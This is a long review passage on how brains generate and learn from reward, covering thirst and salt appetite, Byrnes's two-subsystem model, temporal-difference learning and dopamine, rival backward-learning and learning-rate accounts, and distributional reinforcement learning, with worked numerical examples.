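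Grove and colleagues found, however, that mice can also learn from rehydration. Their mice learned to prefer one fluid to another solely because it hydrated them better, but not if the team silenced dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area after the mice drank. The results may be compatible, because these mice had tasted a fluid that they could associate with the later rehydration, whereas the animals with stomach tubes had tasted nothing. If this explains the difference, taste provides an immediate estimate of the reward, and the change in the blood corrects it.

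Animals keep eating very palatable food past the set point, when eating no longer reduces a need. To explain this, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus to the food's reward that does not depend on drive. This describes overeating reasonably well, but it means that a fall in drive is not the only source of reward.

### The Dead Sea salt experiment

Salt is an unusually clear test case because need can turn it from repellent to attractive. In rats with normal sodium levels, the taste of a salty solution lowers dopamine neuron activity below its resting level. After sodium loss, the same taste excites these neurons more than sugar does, according to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*. Robinson and Berridge (2013) used this reversal in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* to test whether a cue's attraction depends only on past experience with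 it.

Twelve rats were trained in a box with three metal levers that slid out of the walls, each with its own sound. After one lever appeared, a tube delivered a pulse of salt solution into the rat's mouth, with about three times the sodium chloride concentration of seawater. A second lever was followed by sugar solution, and the third by nothing. The rats did not have to press the levers to receive either solution. They soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

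After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with furosemide, a drug that makes the body excrete sodium, and with a hormone that mimics the body's signal of sodium shortage. The rats had never experienced such a shortage. The next day, the experimenters presented the levers again without delivering any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats ran to it, sniffed it and gnawed it, and they pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. Once their sodium had returned to normal, the rats lost most of their interest in the salt lever.

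A model that relies only on stored values predicts that the rats should have backed away from the salt lever. Suppose training left the lever with a value of −1. Temporal-difference learning changes a value only after a prediction error, and no new outcome had yet produced one when the lever first reappeared, so its value was still −1. Multiplying the stored value by the strength of the need doesn't help, because it makes a negative number more negative. Counting "short of sodium" as part of the situation doesn't help either. The rats had never been in that situation, so they had no value stored for it and should at best have been indifferent.

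Robinson and Berridge describe the reversal with a formula that adds a term for the body's present state to the learned value. If the salt lever has a learned value of −1 and the term is 3, its value becomes 2. But the term cannot apply to every cue, or the rats would also have approached the lever that predicted nothing. They must have remembered that the salt lever predicted a salty taste, and re-evaluated that taste according to their present need. This is a kind of model-based learning, in which the animal learns what the cue predicts and the body's state determines how much that outcome is worth. Keramati and Gutkin's theory can also explain the result, if the animal learns which outcome to expect and computes the resulting fall in drive when it meets the cue. The experiment is therefore evidence against stored values as a complete account, and is compatible with a reward function that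 depends on the body's state.

It may not apply to every behaviour or need. Robinson and Berridge note that in earlier studies, rats short of sodium often did not perform actions that would have earned them salt until they had tasted it in that state. The value of cues may therefore change more readily than the value of actions. Salt may also be a special case, since *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes it as the only food known to its authors that can reward or punish depending on the body's state.

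### Several goals or one number

A program learning to play a video game is given its score, but an animal receives only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and its brain has to work out what they are worth. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call this the reward paradox. They propose that animals and people track their distance from desired states on several dimensions at once and act to reduce it. For people, these include learned dimensions, such as financial stability or professional status. A student who has decided to become a lawyer, for example, chooses actions that bring her closer to that state, without having to compare the total reward of every possible future.

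Their main evidence that the brain keeps goals separate comes from an fMRI study in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Pay depended on the number of the scarcer animal, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned two units. Within the frontal cortex, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed how far each choice reduced the imbalance, and activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex followed the size of the imbalance. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge as a limitation that both animals were ultimately worth money. The scans also cannot show whether people needed either region to make their choices.

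An animal can track several goals and still have a single reward. Their own equations combine the distances on all the dimensions into one overall distance, and define reward as the amount by which it falls. Suppose an animal has a water deficit of 3 and a food deficit of 4. If we treat these as the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, its overall distance from its goal is the longest side, 5. Drinking until the water deficit is gone leaves a distance of 4, for a reward of 1. Eating until the food deficit is gone leaves a distance of 3, for a reward of 2, so the animal should eat.

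If the deficits were reversed, the animal should drink, but one that had stored only the numbers 1 and 2 would still eat. An animal therefore needs to know what each outcome supplies and what its body lacks. Once it has computed the rewards, one number for each option is enough to choose between them or to learn from the result. The dopamine neurons that responded to both food and water tones are consistent with such a shared signal, but they don't prove that the brain puts food and water on a common scale.

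### Company and novelty

Animals also seek things that meet no obvious bodily need, as when a kitten chases string or a person finishes a crossword. Juechems and Summerfield point out that artificial agents often learn faster when their designers add a reward for exploring, so curiosity could have evolved because it speeds up learning. That explains why such a reward would be useful, but not which circuit produces it in animals.

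There is some direct evidence for social contact. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a review that has not been peer reviewed, cites work linking a group of dopamine neurons in the rodent brainstem to the experience of social isolation. It also cites cases in which electrical stimulation of the human hypothalamus or midbrain brought on shame, despair or extreme generosity. These cases suggest that deep structures can produce social emotions, but the current may spread to neighbouring fibres, and an emotion evoked by stimulation does not necessarily train behaviour. The evidence is weaker than for thirst, where researchers can measure the concentration of the blood, alter it, and trace the effect to the dopamine neurons.

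### Is the source of reward innate?

Steven Byrnes, who writes on AI safety, proposes that reward comes mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, which he revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are useless early in life and become useful through experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which contains circuits specified by the genome. It runs reflexes and supplies the reward that trains the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes hypothesises that even a desire for justice derives from innate rewards, directly or through learning.

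Byrnes bases his argument for the division on what a genome can specify. A mouse runs from a dark shape that expands overhead, which is often a bird of prey. The genome could not produce this reaction by wiring particular neurons in the visual cortex to an escape circuit, because learning determines which neurons come to represent such a shape. The reaction needs a detector whose wiring is fixed in advance, which the superior colliculus, a visual structure in the brainstem, could provide. By the same reasoning, an innate reward for food needs innate circuits that recognise food by taste.

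Recent atlases that classify mouse neurons by the genes they use show the greatest variety in deep brain structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum contain far more neurons but fewer types. Chen and Macosko argue that a learning system can grow by copying the same units, while each innate drive or reflex needs its own specialised cells.

Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with this interpretation of the atlas data and with help in writing their review, so the interpretation is not independent of him, although the data are. The data also fit other explanations. Breathing and swallowing need specialised circuits whether or not the same regions supply reward, so a variety of cell types is better evidence for innate circuits in general than for an innate reward function. The thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, is among the regions with the greatest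 variety of cell types, although Chen and Macosko list it in neither subsystem.

One objection is that the scheme revives the "triune brain", a discredited theory in which mammals added a rational new brain to an old reptilian one. Byrnes agrees that the theory is wrong but says his division does not depend on it. The earliest vertebrates already had both parts, and even fruit flies have a comparable learning structure. The boundary between the parts is less clear. Chen and Macosko accept that the innate part changes during life, for instance at puberty or when an animal gains fat, but they regard this as resetting priorities rather than learning. Aldosterone's direct action on the amygdala shows that signals of bodily need also reach a region that Byrnes assigns to the learning part. This doesn't refute him, because such a signal could simply inform a learning region about the body, but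 it makes the source of reward harder to locate by anatomy alone.

Juechems and Summerfield's learned set points pose a more basic challenge. If reaching a goal that a person adopted last year is rewarding in itself, then some reward originates in the learning part of the brain. Byrnes can reply that the goal is attractive only because the person associates it with innate rewards such as approval or comfort. If he is right, a goal that no longer leads to any innate reward should gradually become less attractive, whereas a true learned set point should stay rewarding. People do finish races and puzzles for no apparent reward except completion, but an innate drive for mastery or curiosity could also explain that, although these are so far the innate drives with the least evidence.

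## How dopamine neurons compute a reward prediction error

After circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem register a drink as rewarding, the animal still has to learn which sights, sounds and actions lead to the drink. According to the most influential theory, dopamine neurons drive this learning by signalling the error term of temporal-difference learning.

### The rule, with numbers

The algorithm divides time into short steps and stores a value for each situation. At every step it computes

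error = reward + (γ × value of the next situation) − value of the current situation

and corrects the stored value:

new value = old value + (α × error)

Here γ is the discount factor and α (alpha) is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far one error moves the estimate. Because the rule includes the next situation's value as well as any reward, an animal can learn from an improvement in its prospects before any reward arrives.

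Suppose a tone sounds at unpredictable times and a drop of water with a reward of 1 comes one step later. The learning rate is 0.5 and there is no discounting, so γ is 1. Because the tone is unpredictable, we fix the value before it at 0 for simplicity. The value after the water is also 0.

| Trial | Value of the tone at the start | Error at the tone | Error when water is due | Value of the tone at the end |
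|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After long training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After long training, no water | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

On the second trial, for example, the error is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 when the tone starts and 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 when the water arrives. As training continues, the error at the water shrinks towards 0 and the error at the tone grows towards 1.

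With a longer delay, the error should also move gradually backwards from the water to the tone over many trials. If two steps separate the tone from the water, the first trial raises only the value of the later step, to 0.5. On the second trial, the animal enters that step midway through the delay, which produces an error of 0.5 and raises the value of the earlier step to 0.25. The tone itself first produces an error on the third trial.

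### Recordings in monkeys

Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague recognised this pattern in recordings from macaques in 1997. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons in those experiments followed the rule. They fired more after an unexpected reward, or an unexpected cue that predicted one. Their firing did not change when a fully expected reward arrived, and they fired less when an expected reward was omitted. These changes are brief, and *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* puts the increase at one or two hundred milliseconds.

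The match persuaded many neuroscientists that the brain runs some form of temporal-difference learning. But recordings alone could not show that the firing causes learning.

### Adding an error artificially

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested this with a procedure called blocking. If a rat has learned that a tone predicts sugar water and an experimenter then adds a light to the tone, the rat learns little about the light, even though sugar water follows it every time. Prediction error explains this because the tone already predicts the full reward, so the error is 1 − 1 = 0 and cannot drive learning about the light. Dopamine neurons in monkeys also barely respond to the reward under these conditions. If dopamine carries the error, making the neurons fire when the sugar water arrives should cause the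 rat to learn about the light.

The experiment had three stages:

1. During a 30-second tone, rats earned sugar water by putting their heads into a port.
2. The tone and a light came on together, with the same reward. In one group, a laser made dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area fire for a second as each reward arrived. A second group received the same laser pulses between trials, and a third received them with the reward but lacked the gene that makes the neurons sensitive to light.
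3. The light came on alone, without reward, and the team measured how long each rat spent in the port.

On the first test trial, rats that had received stimulation with the reward spent more time in the port than either of the other groups. The difference averaged over all three test trials was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The first trial is the fairer measure because the rats could learn during the test that the light no longer brought sugar water.

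Stimulation might instead have caused a prediction error by making the sugar water more attractive. To test this, the team stimulated dopamine neurons while rats drank one of two equally liked flavours, and the rats' preference did not change. In another experiment, the team replaced the sugar water with plain water. Unstimulated rats soon lost interest in the port, while rats that received stimulation with the water kept visiting it. The stimulated rats still reached the port faster the next day, when the laser was off, but they spent no more time there than the unstimulated rats.

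Steinberg and colleagues had not matched the stimulation to a real reward, but Dudman later reported in *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction* that stimulation at natural strength, delivered at the time of reward, can be enough to make animals start and continue seeking reward.

It is less clear what the rats learned. In the three experiments of *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, rats learned which event followed which, but the cues that preceded dopamine stimulation gained no value of their own. In temporal-difference learning, the error would have changed the cues' stored value. Chang, Gardner and colleagues found that preventing surges of dopamine stopped rats from learning about a change in a reward's flavour that did not alter its value. The error in the formula would be zero in that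 case, so dopamine probably supports learning about what will happen as well as how good it will be.

### How a circuit can subtract one moment from the next

To compute the error, the brain needs the value of the present moment and that of the moment before. It can get both from one group of neurons if their signal reaches the dopamine neurons by two routes, a fast one that excites them and a slower one that inhibits them. The fast route then delivers the present value while the slow route delivers the earlier one.

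Suppose the value signal jumps from 0 to 1 at a tone, stays there for three steps and returns to 0. The fast route has a strength of 0.9, which corresponds to γ, and the slow route has a strength of 1. At the tone, the dopamine neurons receive 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. At each of the next two steps they receive 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. When the signal ends they receive 0 − 1 = −1, a dip that remains unless a reward of 1 arrives at the same moment and cancels it. The −0.1 inputs arise because the value signal stayed flat. A correctly learned value would rise as the reward drew nearer, just fast enough to keep the error at zero.

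In the preprint *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for such a circuit in mice. They used light to activate D1 neurons, cells in the striatum that carry one of the two main types of dopamine receptor, and recorded from dopamine neurons that connect to the same region, the lateral nucleus accumbens. The seven patterns of stimulation included steady trains of pulses and rising and falling ramps. During a steady train, the dopamine neurons fired a burst at the start, then stayed below their resting rate, and dipped when the train ended. A falling ramp produced a strong burst followed by a long dip. The D1 neurons' own firing followed the light, so the subtraction must happen between them and the dopamine neurons.

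D1 neurons inhibit the cells they contact, but the dopamine neurons first responded with a burst of firing that peaked 50 to 100 milliseconds after the light came on. The D1 neurons therefore probably silence other inhibitory neurons that normally suppress the dopamine neurons. The experiment did not identify those inhibitory neurons or the source of the slower inhibition.

The low firing during steady stimulation suggests that γ is below 1, because with γ equal to 1 the firing would have returned to its resting level. From all the responses, the team estimated γ at 0.53 per second, which means a reward two seconds away would count for 0.53 × 0.53, or about 0.28, of an immediate one. This is close to an earlier estimate of 0.56 from mice waiting for rewards, but another study estimated about 0.9.

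The team then stimulated D1 neurons in three parts of the striatum while measuring dopamine with a fluorescent sensor. In each part, dopamine rose and then fell below its starting level. The ratio of the rise to the fall, a proxy for γ, averaged 0.50 in the lateral nucleus accumbens, 0.94 in the dorsomedial striatum and 0.65 in the dorsolateral striatum. With only 13, 7 and 6 mice, these differences were not statistically significant. Dopamine did reliably reach its lowest point sooner in the dorsolateral striatum, after about a quarter of a second, compared with about half a second in the other two regions. The evidence is therefore stronger for a shared computation across regions than for different discount rates in each.

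Making many D1 neurons fire at once shows what the circuit can do, but not whether it does this during learning. Campbell and colleagues therefore trained mice with an odour followed by stimulation of dopamine fibres in the lateral nucleus accumbens, with the stimulation set to match the effect of a drop of water. D1 neurons there gradually came to respond to the odour, as a value signal should, while neurons with the other type of dopamine receptor did not. Dopamine began to rise at the odour and to dip when the stimulation did not come. But these changes were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water, so dopamine in this region may be just part of what normally produces them.

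To test natural learning, the team used muscimol to quiet the lateral nucleus accumbens in mice that had learned to expect water after an odour. The dopamine neurons then responded less to the odour and more to the expected water, while their response to unexpected water stayed about the same. We would expect this if the region supplies the prediction that the neurons subtract. A weaker prediction should also have reduced the dip in the neurons' activity when an expected reward was missing, but the dip didn't change significantly. However, the team withheld the reward on only one trial in ten, which left little data.

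### Learning backwards from rewards to causes

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose a different explanation for the same signals. In temporal-difference learning, an animal learns to predict what follows a cue. In their account, when something important happens, such as a reward, the animal searches its memory for events that came before it more often than chance would predict. Dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its causes. A cue that reliably precedes reward becomes important too, so dopamine neurons come to respond to it.

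The two directions can give different answers. Suppose a tone sounds in 10 of 100 short periods, and water follows every tone and comes at no other time. The tone precedes 100% of rewards, compared with the 10% that chance would give. If an experimenter adds 10 unannounced drops of water, the tone still predicts water perfectly, but it now precedes only half of the 20 rewards. The animal can recover the forward prediction from the backward one with Bayes' rule:

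P(reward given tone) = P(tone given reward) × P(reward) ÷ P(tone)

With the extra drops, this is 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 1, so an animal that learns backwards can still predict what will follow the tone.

In most experiments, including those on blocking, the two theories predict nearly the same dopamine signal. Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests in which the predictions should differ, and measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, where the evidence for prediction errors had been strongest.

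| Situation | Temporal-difference prediction | Backward-learning prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained mice receive sugar water at random, every 12 seconds on average | Response to sugar water shrinks slightly with experience | Response grows | Grew in every mouse |
| A longer wait than usual precedes a random reward | Smaller response | Larger response | Larger |
| The delay from tone to reward changes permanently from 3 to 9 seconds | Weaker response to the tone; dip at 3 seconds | Little change; no dip | No significant change; no dip |
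| Reward stops following the tone | Response to the tone disappears along with licking | Response outlasts licking | Outlasted licking |
| A second tone sounds before the first tone's reward has come | Dip | Small rise | Small rise |
| Two cues in a row lead to reward | Response appears at the later cue first | Responses to both grow together | Grew together |
| A laser suppresses dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward | No learning; dip at the first cue | Slower learning; rise at the first cue | Every mouse learned; rise at the first cue |

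The dopamine response to random rewards is hard to reconcile with the standard theory. A completely unexpected reward should produce the largest possible error, so the response should start at its peak. A slowly acquired taste for sugar is unlikely to explain the mismatch, because the mice licked eagerly from the first drop.

Another test is less persuasive. Jeong and colleagues argue that a temporal-difference error should develop in step with behaviour, but the response to the tone reached its peak before the mice began to lick in anticipation. However, in their own theory, mice start licking only once the learned association passes a threshold, and a temporal-difference model could include a threshold too.

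Evidence is mixed on whether the error signal moves gradually backward in time from the reward to the cue during learning. Jeong and colleagues saw no such movement between tone and reward, although Amo, Matias and colleagues had reported a gradual shift in mice earlier the same year. In *Dynamic mesolimbic dopamine signaling during action sequence learning and expectation violation*, Collins, Greenfield and colleagues (2016) also found that dopamine began to rise progressively earlier in a sequence of actions as rats learned it.

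Defenders of temporal-difference learning can also question how the tests represent time, because the algorithm's predictions depend on which moments count as separate situations and on whether the time between trials has a value. Jeong and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out every choice, but reply that the theory is impossible to refute if its defenders can make any choice after the fact, and that the usual choices fail.

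### The dispute over extra rewards

Jeong and colleagues found that the response to a tone faded faster when they added unannounced extra rewards than when they stopped rewarding the tone altogether. This fits backward learning, because the tone now preceded a smaller share of the rewards.

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) compared mice that received the extra rewards without warning with mice that received them after a different cue. In both cases the original cue precedes a smaller share of all rewards, so backward learning seems to predict a weaker response to it in both. But licking and dopamine responses to the original cue fell only when the extra rewards came without warning.

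Burrell (2025), in *Temporal difference learning models explain behavior and dopamine during contingency degradation*, argues that the forward theory can account for this. One way is to give the time between trials its own value. Rewards that arrive without warning raise that value, so the original cue signals a smaller improvement over it. If another cue signals the extra rewards, more of their value attaches to that cue.

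*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* offers a competing explanation, that mice may partly treat two cues that lead to the same reward as one. When a second cue precedes the extra rewards, every reward still follows a cue, and this shared association protects the original cue. Extra rewards without a cue also weaken the shared association. The explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the result was known, so it needs an experiment that measures how much mice confuse the two cues.

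In a related experiment on rats, a causal-learning model described the dopamine responses better than a standard reinforcement-learning model did (Garr, Cheng and Jeong, 2024, *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*). The comparison again depends on which version of temporal-difference learning is used as the standard.

### How the spacing of rewards affects learning

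Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, studied the speed of learning rather than the shape of the dopamine signal. They taught thirsty mice that a quarter-second tone predicted sugar water. One group waited about 60 seconds between trials and had 50 trials a day, while another waited about 600 seconds and had six. The first group needed an average of 94 trials to start licking at the tone, and the second needed 8.8. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 and 3.6 trials respectively. Mice with ten times the spacing thus learned about ten times as much per trial, so both groups took about the same total time to learn.

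The same proportion held for gaps from 30 to 600 seconds, but not for gaps of an hour, with which mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3.

Mice that had six trials a day with 60-second gaps learned slowly, even when they spent extra time in the apparatus, so having fewer trials a day did not explain the result. When the team filled the 600-second gaps with other tones, mice still learned quickly, so the spacing of sounds did not explain it either. To separate the spacing of rewards from the spacing of cues, the team kept the 60-second gap but rewarded only half the tones. Mice then needed about 45 rewards to learn, roughly half as many as when every tone was rewarded.

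Backward learning offers a reason for this. The animal updates its estimate of what precedes reward only when a reward comes. That estimate should cover the same period as its estimates of how common tones and rewards are. If the period is the past hour, an animal rewarded every minute makes 60 updates, so each should count for about a sixtieth of the estimate. An animal rewarded every ten minutes makes only six, so each should count for about a sixth.

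In most temporal-difference models, by contrast, the modeller chooses the learning rate. Burke and colleagues tried many settings of a version that assigns value to the time between trials, and none reproduced the proportion. When they added a learning rate that grew with the gap between rewards, the model came close to the behaviour, but it still took longer to learn when rewards were widely spaced and did not match the final size of the dopamine response. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for a rule about learning speed, but weaker evidence against temporal-difference errors, because the algorithm might only need a better theory of the learning rate.

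A third kind of theory is based on the timing of events. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* compares the rate of reward during a cue with the overall rate in the same place. If rewards come once a minute overall but once every two seconds during a tone, the rate during the tone is thirty times the overall rate. Rewarding only half the tones halves both rates and leaves their ratio unchanged, so Burke and colleagues argue that such theories wrongly predict that the number of rewards needed for learning will stay the same.

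They also found that in mice rewarded on half the trials, dopamine began to rise at the tone after about 25 unrewarded trials, but began to dip at a missing reward only after about 107. In the standard theory, the dip should develop with the rise or before it. A dip is harder to detect than a rise, because the dopamine neurons that Campbell and colleagues recorded fired fewer than three spikes a second at rest and so had little room to fall. This may explain part of the lag, but probably not all of it, because even relative to its own final size, the dip grew much later than the response to the tone.

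### Dopamine as a learning rate

In the temporal-difference rule, the change in value is the learning rate times the prediction error. The standard theory holds that dopamine signals the error. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023), Coddington, Lindo and Dudman argue instead that dopamine sets the learning rate for the animal's policy, the rule that selects its actions.

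If dopamine carries the prediction error, extra dopamine should cause learning by itself, but if it sets the learning rate, extra dopamine should only amplify an error computed elsewhere in the brain. For example, an error of 0.4 and a learning rate of 0.5 give a correction of 0.2, and doubling the dopamine doubles the correction to 0.4. If the error is 0, extra dopamine changes nothing. In the blocking experiment of Steinberg and colleagues, the error in value should have been close to zero, yet stimulating dopamine neurons produced learning. This is evidence against the theory that dopamine only scales errors in value. It is weaker evidence against a theory about policies, because an action may still have room to improve after the reward has become predictable.

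Campbell and colleagues trained mice with odours and dopamine stimulation, and they present their results as contrary to the 2023 findings because the mice developed error-like responses. Those responses were so small that the two sets of results may differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. Burke and colleagues see common ground between the learning-rate proposal and their own, since in both, dopamine controls how much an animal learns from an event. They add that only backward learning explains why the spacing of rewards matters.

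### Dopamine as motivation

Dopamine may also affect what an animal does now. Rats that have recently earned rewards often begin the next trial sooner. Hamid, Berke and colleagues found in *Mesolimbic dopamine signals the value of work* (2016) that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens rose with the recent rate of reward. They think dopamine signals how worthwhile effort is at the moment, and that more dopamine makes the animal act more vigorously.

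Dopamine that climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward can be a temporal-difference error, although it seems more like a signal that sustains effort because an error should be brief. If value rises through 1, 2, 4 and 8 as the reward gets closer, the differences between successive steps are 1, 2 and 4, which also form a ramp. Collins and colleagues saw dopamine ramps while rats carried out a sequence of actions. The ramps eventually faded in well-trained rats, leaving a brief rise at the earliest unexpected sign of reward. The rats were still working, so the fading is easier to explain if dopamine signals an error than if it sustains effort.

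Researchers can separate learning from motivation by changing dopamine at different moments. *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* describes mice that chose between two sides according to what they saw. Using light to switch dopamine neurons on or off at the time of the outcome changed what the mice learned to choose, but doing so when the picture appeared did not. Dopamine at the time of the picture was therefore not needed for these choices, although it might still affect how quickly or energetically an animal acts. The two roles are compatible, because dopamine could serve each at a different time or in a different part of the brain.

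### Common ground and open questions

In all these accounts, dopamine neurons respond strongly to unexpected rewards and, with training, come to respond to cues that predict reward. Each account also involves some kind of comparison. Jeong and colleagues reject the standard error in expected value, but even their account includes errors in the expected rate of events. In all but a purely motivational view, which few researchers hold, dopamine plays a part in learning.

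They disagree about whether the comparison is between one moment's value and the next, or between how often a cue comes before reward and how often the cue occurs anyway. They also disagree about whether dopamine supplies the direction of a correction or only its size, and whether the result is a stored value or knowledge of which event follows which. The circuit that Campbell and colleagues found makes the first comparison physically plausible, but it doesn't explain why the response to random sugar water grows with experience, or why animals learn so much more from widely spaced rewards.

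The experiments also come from few laboratories. One at the University of California, San Francisco, ran both the eleven tests and the work on spacing, and one at Harvard produced both the circuit study and the main reply. Most of their recordings come from the nucleus accumbens, and dopamine neurons that connect to other regions may signal something different.

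## What dopamine tells its different targets

If the recordings described so far are representative of the whole dopamine system, then at any moment dopamine carries the same single number to every region it reaches. This fits the wide branching of each dopamine neuron and the temporal-difference rule, which has a single error term for each moment. *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, 2020) describes this broadcast as the established theory. Regions could still learn different things from the same broadcast, because their synapses differ in their activity just before it arrives.

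If the broadcast view is right, all dopamine neurons should switch from firing less to firing more at the same size of reward. An event that raises dopamine in one region should not lower it in another, and if one region responds more to water than to a puff of air, the others should too. Anything worse than expected should lower dopamine everywhere, and a surprise unrelated to reward should leave it unchanged. Each of these predictions has failed in at least one experiment. Some of the failures could be explained by dopamine neurons computing different versions of the same error, but others involve events unrelated to reward.

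### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

In the standard rule, positive and negative errors of the same size move an estimate equally far. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, propose that some dopamine neurons weight positive errors more heavily, others weight negative errors more heavily, and each neuron uses its own prediction.

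Suppose a tone precedes a reward of either 0 or 10, with equal chance. The standard rule settles on the average, 5. If a neuron weights positive errors by 0.2 and negative errors by 0.8, its prediction V stops moving when the two pulls balance:

0.2 × (10 − V) = 0.8 × V

This gives V = 2. A reward of 10 then produces an error of +8, which counts for 1.6, and a reward of 0 produces an error of −2, which also counts for 1.6. Other weights give other predictions:

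| Weight on positive errors | Weight on negative errors | Prediction | Error if a reward of 5 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | +3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 8 | −3 |

The same reward should therefore make one neuron fire more and another fire less. The spread between the predictions also reflects how uncertain the reward is, which the average does not. If the tone always preceded a reward of exactly 5, all the predictions would settle on 5. With enough neurons, the predictions describe the whole distribution of possible rewards. AI researchers developed this method, called distributional reinforcement learning, which can at least double the performance of some deep-learning systems.

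Dabney and colleagues looked for it in recordings of identified dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area of mice. On each trial the mouse received one of seven amounts of liquid, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, at random. A drop of 5 microlitres significantly raised the firing of 13 of the 40 neurons and lowered the firing of 10. The reward size at which a neuron switched from firing less to firing more in one half of the data predicted where it switched in the other half, so the variation between neurons was not noise. Differences between mice did not fully explain it either, since in the animal with the most recorded neurons, the same drop raised the firing of 6 of 16 neurons and lowered that of 5.

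In a second task, odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward. Some neurons responded to the 50% odour almost as strongly as to the 90% odour, while others responded to it almost as weakly as to the 10% odour. Of 31 neurons, 10 were significantly "optimistic" and 9 significantly "pessimistic", compared with about three in total expected by chance.

Neurons could differ in these ways for many reasons, but the theory specifically predicts that neurons that weight positive errors more heavily should switch at larger rewards, as in the table. The recordings showed a strong correlation of this kind. *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* reports that the team could also reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the neurons' firing rates. The analysis left out the first 200 milliseconds after each reward, when firing rose regardless of the amount. The differences were therefore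 found in the later part of the response, and the early burst needs a separate explanation.

*Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* derives the unequal weights from a model in which neurons rescale the rewards they respond to. If the model is right, a code for the whole distribution of rewards could be a by-product of how neurons fit a wide range of rewards into a limited range of firing rates.

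### What the striatum learns from them

If dopamine neurons teach the striatum a distribution of possible rewards, the striatum should store more than the average reward. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues trained mice on six odours (*An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). Two predicted no water, two predicted exactly 4 microlitres, and two predicted either 2 or 6 microlitres with equal chance. The four rewarded odours predicted the same average amount, and the mice licked about equally for them, so a striatum that stored only averages should respond to all four alike, apart from differences due to smell.

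The team recorded 13,997 neurons in the striatum of 12 mice. Just before the water came, the pattern of activity was more similar for two odours with the same possible outcomes than for two odours with different ones. A decoder trained to tell one fixed odour from one variable odour could also tell the other two apart better than chance, so the pattern did not depend only on the particular smells. However, this evidence comes from the population, and fewer single neurons tracked the variance of the reward than would be expected from responses to the odours alone.

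Lowet and colleagues attribute the code to the striatum's two main cell types, D1 and D2 neurons. In their model, rises in dopamine change D1 synapses more, while dips change D2 synapses more. D1 neurons therefore learn mostly from positive errors and make higher predictions than D2 neurons. If a reward is equally likely to be 2 or 6 microlitres, a weight of 0.8 on positive errors gives a prediction of 5.2 microlitres, and a weight of 0.2 gives 2.8. Imaging and optogenetic experiments supported this division, with D1 neurons preferentially encoding the upper end of the reward distribution and D2 neurons the lower end.

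When Lowet and colleagues destroyed the dopamine inputs, the code for the distribution became disorganised, but the code for average reward survived. This supports a role for dopamine in distributional learning, but it is harder to explain with the standard theory, in which the brain uses dopamine to learn the average. The average might reach the striatum from elsewhere, since they note that value signals occur throughout the brain and are especially common in neurons that connect to the striatum. They also acknowledge that other researchers have explained the 2020 dopamine data differently, and that some doubt there is a code for probability at all.

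A similar code exists outside the dopamine system. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports that single neurons in the monkey anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region, differ in their value predictions, and that these differences correlate with how strongly the neurons weight positive and negative errors. The finding doesn't show whether dopamine produced the code there.

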